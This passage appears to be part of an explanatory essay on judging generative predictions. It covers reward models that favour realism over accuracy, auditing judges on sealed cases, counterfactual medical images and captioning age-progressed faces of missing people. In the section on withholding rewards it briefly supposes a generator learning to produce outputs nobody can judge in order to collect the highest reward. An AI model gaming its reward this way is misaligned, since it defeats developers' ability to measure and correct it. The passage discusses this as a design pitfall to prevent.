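A lucky guess can also earn a high reward on a single case. If a forecaster answers fair coin tosses with 0% or 100%, they will score better on about half of the tosses than an honest forecaster who always says 50%. Over twenty tosses, the guesser needs at least sixteen correct answers to get the better total score, and the chance of that is 0.6%. Developers can therefore limit the effect of luck by averaging a proper score over enough cases before changing the model much.

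Averaging does less to improve the reasoning behind a forecast. Xu et al. warn that a reward based on one outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. A bad argument gets the same reward as a good one if both lead to the same probability.

### Showing the judge the outcome

Outcome rewards work best when software can measure closeness. Where it can't, as with the likeness of a face, developers can still train a reward model on labels from people who saw the outcome. In the example of the two adult faces, showing labellers the real adult photograph might raise the share of labels that favour the closer face from 51.6% to, say, 80%. However, this method needs a later photograph for every training case, and few archives have them.

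Such training cannot supply information that the judge lacks when it is used. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a video model to generate the outcome of each of several possible actions by a simulated robot arm, and the simulator recorded what actually happened. They used 32,000 such pairs to train and test a reward model that predicts from the generated video how well the action went in the simulator.

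In a test with five possible actions, the reward model picked the best one 33.1% of the time when given generated videos. A version given no video was right 30.0% of the time, and one given the recording of the real action was right 50.5% of the time. The generated videos therefore added little, even though the training labels came from real outcomes.

While training a generator, developers can go further and give the judge the outcome of every case it scores. Wen and colleagues tried the simplest version, rewarding a model only for correct answers or programs. Correctness increased, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer who measured only approval might have rejected the better training method.

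### Pairs that look equally real

A developer could also stop a reward model from relying on realism by training it on pairs of predictions that are about equally realistic. For age progression, the developer could generate many faces for each person, have people rate their realism and keep only pairs with nearly equal ratings. The label would identify the face closer to the real adult photograph. Always preferring the more realistic face would then be right about half the time, so the reward model would have to use other features to reduce its loss.

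Li and colleagues built 160,000 training pairs by changing one property of a video at a time, such as the order or smoothness of the motion. A reward model trained only on these pairs scored 3.8 points higher on VBench-2.0, a benchmark of video quality, than VideoReward, which started from the same model and used a larger set of human labels. When they trained VideoReward further on the pairs, its score rose from 56.3% to 63.5%. A generator trained with the improved version scored 51.5 on the same benchmark, and one trained with the original scored 49.0. These results show better judgements of quality and motion, but the tests didn't compare videos with what really happened.

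Software can make such pairs cheaply, without labellers. But a judge trained on them learns only about faults that somebody thought to introduce, and it can end up rejecting too many real examples. *TRAVL*'s training raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on impossible videos from 3.3% to 52.7%, but the model also rejected more real ones.

Editing can also leave traces. If a developer makes a wrong answer by widening the jaw in a real adult photograph, the reward model may learn to detect the editing. Running both photographs through the same editing software, but changing the jaw in only one, would make this harder.

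### Separate scores for realism and accuracy

With a single score, a developer can't tell how much of a reward comes from realism. Scoring realism and accuracy separately lets the developer choose the weights and see if one rises while the other falls. When Yuan and colleagues used WMReward to select videos that MAGI-1 had made from written descriptions, the share that passed an automatic physics check rose from 25.0% to 32.8%, but the share that matched the description fell from 54.4% to 45.3%, a drop that a combined score could have hidden.

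Kong and colleagues found that predicting separate scores can also improve a reward model. Their reward model predicts progress, correctness of the goal, handling, safety and stability, as well as overall quality. When they used its choices to select training examples, the robot succeeded in 76.25% of trials, compared with 74.57% when the reward model predicted only overall quality.

A score may not measure what its name suggests. VideoReward already has a separate score for motion, which Li and colleagues used in the test with reordered videos. If labellers score realism and accuracy separately but can't see the outcome, their accuracy scores will probably just measure plausibility.

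### Withholding the reward

Some cases give a judge too little information, and a developer can leave them out of training. Kong and colleagues tested a version of this in which their reward model could replace an existing training example with the action it scored highest. It did so in 310 of 384 test cases, and 219 of the replacements were worse than the originals. The average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the good replacements gained more in total than the bad ones lost.

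They then trained a second program, the auditor, on cases in which the reward model had given a high score to an action that went badly. A replacement then needed both a clear lead in the score and a low estimated risk of such a mistake. This cut the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 were worse. In separate training runs, the robot's success rate was 73.25% with the original examples, 74.23% with every replacement, 74.78% when only the lead was required and 76.25% when both conditions were. Despite the overall gain, success fell by one point on one of the four groups of tasks.

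A developer who withholds rewards also has to decide what number the generator gets instead. Rewards based on the Brier score run from −1 to 0, so entering 0 for an unjudgeable output would give it the highest possible reward. The generator could then learn to produce outputs that nobody can judge. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gives a missing forecast either −1 or −0.25. The −0.25 penalty equals the reward for forecasting 50%, so a model that can forecast the event better than that scores higher on average by answering. For details that the judge can't assess, such as hair colour, the simplest solution is to leave them out of the score for every candidate.

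### Auditing the judge

Each remedy can fail without any sign of it in the reward, so the developer needs cases with known outcomes that neither the judge nor the generator has encountered. A human auditor seals these cases before training and splits the data by person.

The auditor first checks how often the judge prefers the prediction closer to the truth, then splits the pairs by whether that prediction is also the more realistic one. A judge that only follows realism will be right on every pair where it is and wrong on all the others, which its overall result of 52% would not reveal. The sealed set should also contain real photographs or recordings, because a judge that rejects most of them, as the physics judge did, will push a generator away from reality.

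The judge needs a separate test in the role it will play. If developers plan to choose the best of sixteen outputs, the auditor should generate sixteen for each sealed case and calculate

share of possible gain = (accuracy of the pick − average accuracy) / (best accuracy − average accuracy)

For the judge that follows realism, this is 0.11/1.77, or about 6%. The number of candidates should match the planned use, because adding more does not always help. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026), one reward model that chose among answers to questions about videos did slightly worse with six candidates than with four. With eight, the paper's two reward models were only modestly better than picking the most common answer.

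The auditor should run the test before training and repeat it on fresh outputs at several points during training, because the generator's outputs change and the judge may be worse at comparing the new ones. The auditor should stop the training if the reward keeps rising while accuracy on the sealed cases does not.

Sealed cases become a less reliable test each time the developer reuses them. If twenty judges guess at random on the same 400 pairs, the best will be right about 54.7% of the time. The auditor should therefore keep one batch sealed until the developer has chosen the final judge and generator.

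## Judging a prediction whose outcome cannot be checked

Sealed cases show how well a generator performs on average, but a detective or doctor has to decide about one person, often before the outcome can be known. An evaluator can still look at the method's results for other people, check the prediction for impossible features, and compare it with other predictions. These checks support weaker conclusions than the true outcome would.

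### Borrowing a track record

A method's results for other people support a new prediction only if the new case resembles the tested ones in population, input and how far ahead the method predicts. To check the input, the evaluator can mix the new photograph with the test photographs and ask a colleague which one looks different. If the colleague picks the new one because it is the only blurred one, the evaluator should blur the test photographs and test the method on them again. If the new prediction looks further ahead than the tested ones, the mismatch is harder to fix because the evaluator needs people with longer records.

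Even when past cases closely match the new one, there may be too few of them to show how reliable the method is. The conference test by Donato and colleagues had 105 viewers, but only two women for them to find. If a third woman came from the same population, her recognition rate would have a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range between the first two women's rates. Even a method that succeeded in 30 out of 30 similar cases could plausibly fail in one case out of ten.

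Resolved cases may also be easier than unresolved ones, for instance if healthier patients are more likely to return for a second scan.

### Ruling out the impossible

If a prediction shows something that can't happen, an evaluator can tell that it is wrong in at least that respect without knowing the true outcome. For example, the brain's ventricles visibly widen with age. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) uses this to test generated scans, measuring the ventricles at the ages when 30 people had real follow-up scans. Without the follow-up scans, an evaluator could still question a prediction in which an ageing patient's ventricles shrink.

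Shrinking ventricles are unusual but possible, since measurements vary and draining excess fluid can narrow them. The evaluator should therefore run the same check on pairs of real scans. If 5% of the real pairs fail, a prediction's failure is evidence against it but doesn't prove it wrong.

Passing such a check is very weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. Suppose 20 of a program's 100 predictions are accurate and all 20 pass, but so do 72 of the 80 inaccurate ones. A prediction that passes then has a 22% chance of being accurate, up from 20% before the check.

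### When predictors agree

If two programs produce similar faces, it is tempting to treat each as confirmation of the other. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

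p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, they would both accept 2.1%. In those researchers' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families made little difference. Shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another.

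Checking for contradictions reveals some errors that two models share. If both models label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, they must share an error. But if both label only the false statement as true, each model is consistent and the two agree, so the check won't detect the error.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Numerical forecasts have the same weakness. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors in estimating quantities correlate at about 0.65. At that correlation, the typical error of an average of 15 equally good models is 82% of a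 single model's, compared with 26% if their errors were independent.

Similar training text is one possible cause, and similar training images can also make image generators agree. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven diffusion models trained on the same small photographs. The models turned the same random noise into similar pictures despite their different designs and training methods. Two companies' age progressions might therefore agree because both companies used the same collection of faces.

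Independent errors cancel out when outputs are blended. In *Four heads are better than one*, Bruce, Ness and colleagues showed people a video of an unfamiliar woman, and each person then worked with an operator to build a picture of her face from memory. A blend of four people's pictures averaged 5.4 out of 10 for likeness, compared with 4.25 for the separate pictures and 5.5 for the best of the four. Blending four outputs from one program would help less, because they all share the program's systematic errors.

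Agreement between forensic artists is also some evidence of accuracy. In their 2016 comparison of eight artists, Erickson and colleagues found that similarity between the artists' versions predicted similarity to the real person. An evaluator who wants to rely on agreement should measure how well it tracks accuracy in resolved cases, using the same predictors.

### States that will never occur

No later record can show how a treated patient would have fared without the drug. Researchers call a generated scan of that untreated state a counterfactual image. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, score such images by three axioms that hold in every causal model. Let f(x, p, p*) be the image a program generates to show what x, an image taken under condition p, would have looked like under p*.

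- **Composition:** f(x, p, p) = x. If the program is asked for the condition that already holds, the image should not change.
- **Effectiveness:** the condition visible in f(x, p, p*) should be p*. A scan generated as "untreated" should look like an untreated patient's.
- **Reversibility:** f(f(x, p, p*), p*, p) = x. Changing the condition and changing it back should restore the original, as in the round trip used to score face ageing. This applies only if the real process is invertible, which is usually hard to know.

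The scores measure how far a program departs from these rules. Measuring effectiveness usually requires a classifier to identify the condition from the image, and the classifier can be wrong. Repeating the composition test can reveal damage that builds up slowly. One program that Monteiro and colleagues tested on coloured digits had an error of 5.98 after one pass and 17.36 after ten, close to the 19.04 of a program that ignored the input image.

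A program that returns every image unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. But it does poorly on the third score, effectiveness. When Monteiro and colleagues asked for a different digit, it produced the right one only 10.5% of the time. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore calls the three scores inconclusive unless one program does best on all of them.

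#### A wrong answer that satisfies all three axioms

A perfect result on all three doesn't guarantee that the image is right. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives a numerical example, adapted here to a drug trial. Suppose treated patients lose between 0 and 1 millilitre of brain tissue in a year, with every amount equally likely, and untreated patients lose between 1 and 2. A treated patient has lost 0.8. How much would she have lost without the drug?

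Program A adds 1 to a treated patient's loss and answers 1.8. Program B subtracts the loss from 2 and answers 1.2. Both reproduce the results of the trial exactly, because each patient is in only one group. Both also satisfy the axioms:

| Test | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for "treated" again | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ask for "untreated" | 1.8, within the untreated range | 1.2, within the untreated range |
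| Change back to "treated" | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 |

At most one of the two programs can be right about this patient, but realistic scans drawn from their answers would look equally convincing. The axioms don't rule out either program because each describes a possible causal model.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a single answer by assuming that patients keep their rank. Someone who loses more tissue than 80% of treated patients would, if untreated, also lose more than 80% of untreated patients do, which gives 1.8. They prove that a version of this assumption, together with some technical conditions, gives a single answer for whole images too. But a doctor might reasonably doubt that patients keep their rank. If the drug helps most where the disease is most aggressive, the patients who do best on it could be the ones who would have done worst without it, as in Program B.

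The evaluator can report that the drug saves 1 millilitre on average, since both programs predict this and the trial supports it. The trial shows only that this patient would have lost between 1 and 2 millilitres without treatment. If a single scan shows a loss of 1.8 millilitres, its caption should state the assumption about ranks.

#### Newer tests of counterfactual images

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, tested six programs that change the volume of one brain region. They added scores for realism and for minimality, which means leaving the other regions unchanged. The program that came closest to the requested volumes made blurry scans. The program with the most realistic scans had almost perfect composition, but its error for the ventricles was about three times the first program's. All six changed regions they should have left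 alone, though some of those changes may be correct, because ventricles that widen inside a skull of fixed size must take space from other regions.

Other recent work replaces the missing outcome with assumptions or simulations. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) checks whether generated chest X-rays follow an assumed causal diagram, so it can't show that the diagram is right. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) tests new scores on five simulated models, ranging from a perfect one to one that ignores its input. This can show that a score detects known faults, but not that a real patient's scan is free of them. De Sousa Ribeiro, who helped develop the axiom scores, writes with colleagues that the scores "should not be construed as evidence of causal validity".

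### A face twenty-five years on

Suppose a boy was last photographed at 10, and the police want a picture of him at 35. The developers of an ageing program have tested it on 200 people photographed at 10 and again up to eight years later. After correction for guessing, judges recognised 76% of them from predictions two years ahead, 69% at four years, 62% at six and 55% at eight.

The evaluator should first look for adults of 35 who have a photograph from the age of 10, since testing the model on them, with the later photographs held back, would take only days. If there is no such archive, the evaluator should check that the boy resembles the people in the existing test and that his photograph is about as good as theirs. Both conditions hold in this case, but the prediction covers three times as many years as the test did.

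Extending the trend to 25 years doesn't give a reliable estimate. A straight line through the four results falls by 3.5 points a year and reaches zero before 25 years. A curve that loses a tenth of its height every two years fits the same results to within a point, but gives 23% at 25 years. Since faces change little during people's twenties, recognition might also level off near 50%. A test on 200 people can't distinguish between these possibilities.

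The evaluator may report the 55% result at eight years, how well the unaltered photograph did in the same test, and that the new picture shows nothing impossible. The evaluator has to leave the recognition rate at 35 blank, much as a developer can withhold a reward from an output that nobody can judge. The report must also leave out any claim that one candidate face is more likely than another.

The program can produce many faces at 35, but nobody has tested whether they vary enough. The evaluator should call their spread "the program's range" and attach no probability to it. Showing the police a predicted face at 18 would also help them see where the tested part of the prediction ends.

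### Presenting an unverified prediction

A caption for the boy's picture might read: "These are four possible faces at 35, computed from a photograph taken at 10. Tests cover ages up to 18, and at that age viewers recognised 55 in 100 people. Hair, weight and skin are guesses." The British charity Missing People describes an age progression as "an artist's interpretation" of what someone may look like. This is a fair warning about the whole picture, but viewers can't learn from it which features to ignore.

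The four faces should be random draws from the program, because choosing the most convincing ones would hide some of the uncertainty. Viewers also shouldn't treat them as the limits of what is possible. Even if the program is perfectly calibrated, the real jaw width will fall outside the range of the four draws 40% of the time.

No one appears to have tested whether such captions or error rates change how people use a picture. There is some evidence on showing several faces. From 2012 to 2017, the National Science Foundation funded a University of Arkansas project that planned to study posters with several age progressions of one child. The closest completed experiment, by Bruce and colleagues, used pictures built from witnesses' memories.

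In one part of the study, people who knew the women tried to name them. In another, strangers compared the pictures with line-ups of six photographs, and half of the line-ups did not include the woman.

| Pictures shown | Correctly named by people who knew her | Correct answers by strangers | Wrong person chosen by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38% | 21% | 75% |
| Blend of the four | 28% | 41% | 48% |
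| Best single picture | 22% | 27% | 66% |
| Worst single picture | 16% | 28% | 68% |

The differences in naming were not statistically significant, but a later student project that Bruce and colleagues describe found a clearer benefit. Students recognised 17% of their classmates from one picture, 42% from four and 56% from a blend. Among strangers, the blend did significantly better than the other three conditions taken together. Bruce and colleagues suggest that one of several pictures may trigger a memory when the others fail, but that the variety creates false matches for someone comparing faces. If this applies to age progressions, several faces would suit a poster aimed at people who may know the missing man, but would not suit an officer checking strangers against the poster.

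The last real photograph should normally appear beside a prediction, so that readers can see what the program or artist started from. A report for a doctor, a detective or a family deciding how far to trust the prediction should include both. On posters for the public, the photograph alone may work better, at least over the lengths of time that researchers have tested, because showing the two together harmed recognition in Charman and Carol's experiment.

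### The case for one vivid picture

Campaigners can object that people glance at a poster for a second or two, and that one large face will hold their attention better than four small faces with a paragraph of caveats. This is plausible, but the experiments described here did not measure attention, because the participants had agreed to look.

That is a good reason to use one picture when the aim is to remind people of a case and somebody will check every tip before acting on it. If the chin is wrong, the police lose some time. It is a bad reason when viewers may act on the picture themselves, as they did with the invented face of the immigration agent in Minneapolis, or when a doctor might change a treatment because of one predicted scan.

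A campaign can also show one large face at a time and still be open about the uncertainty. A charity with four candidate faces can print a different one in each town. An inaccurate face would then mislead only some viewers, and the police could record which version prompted each tip.
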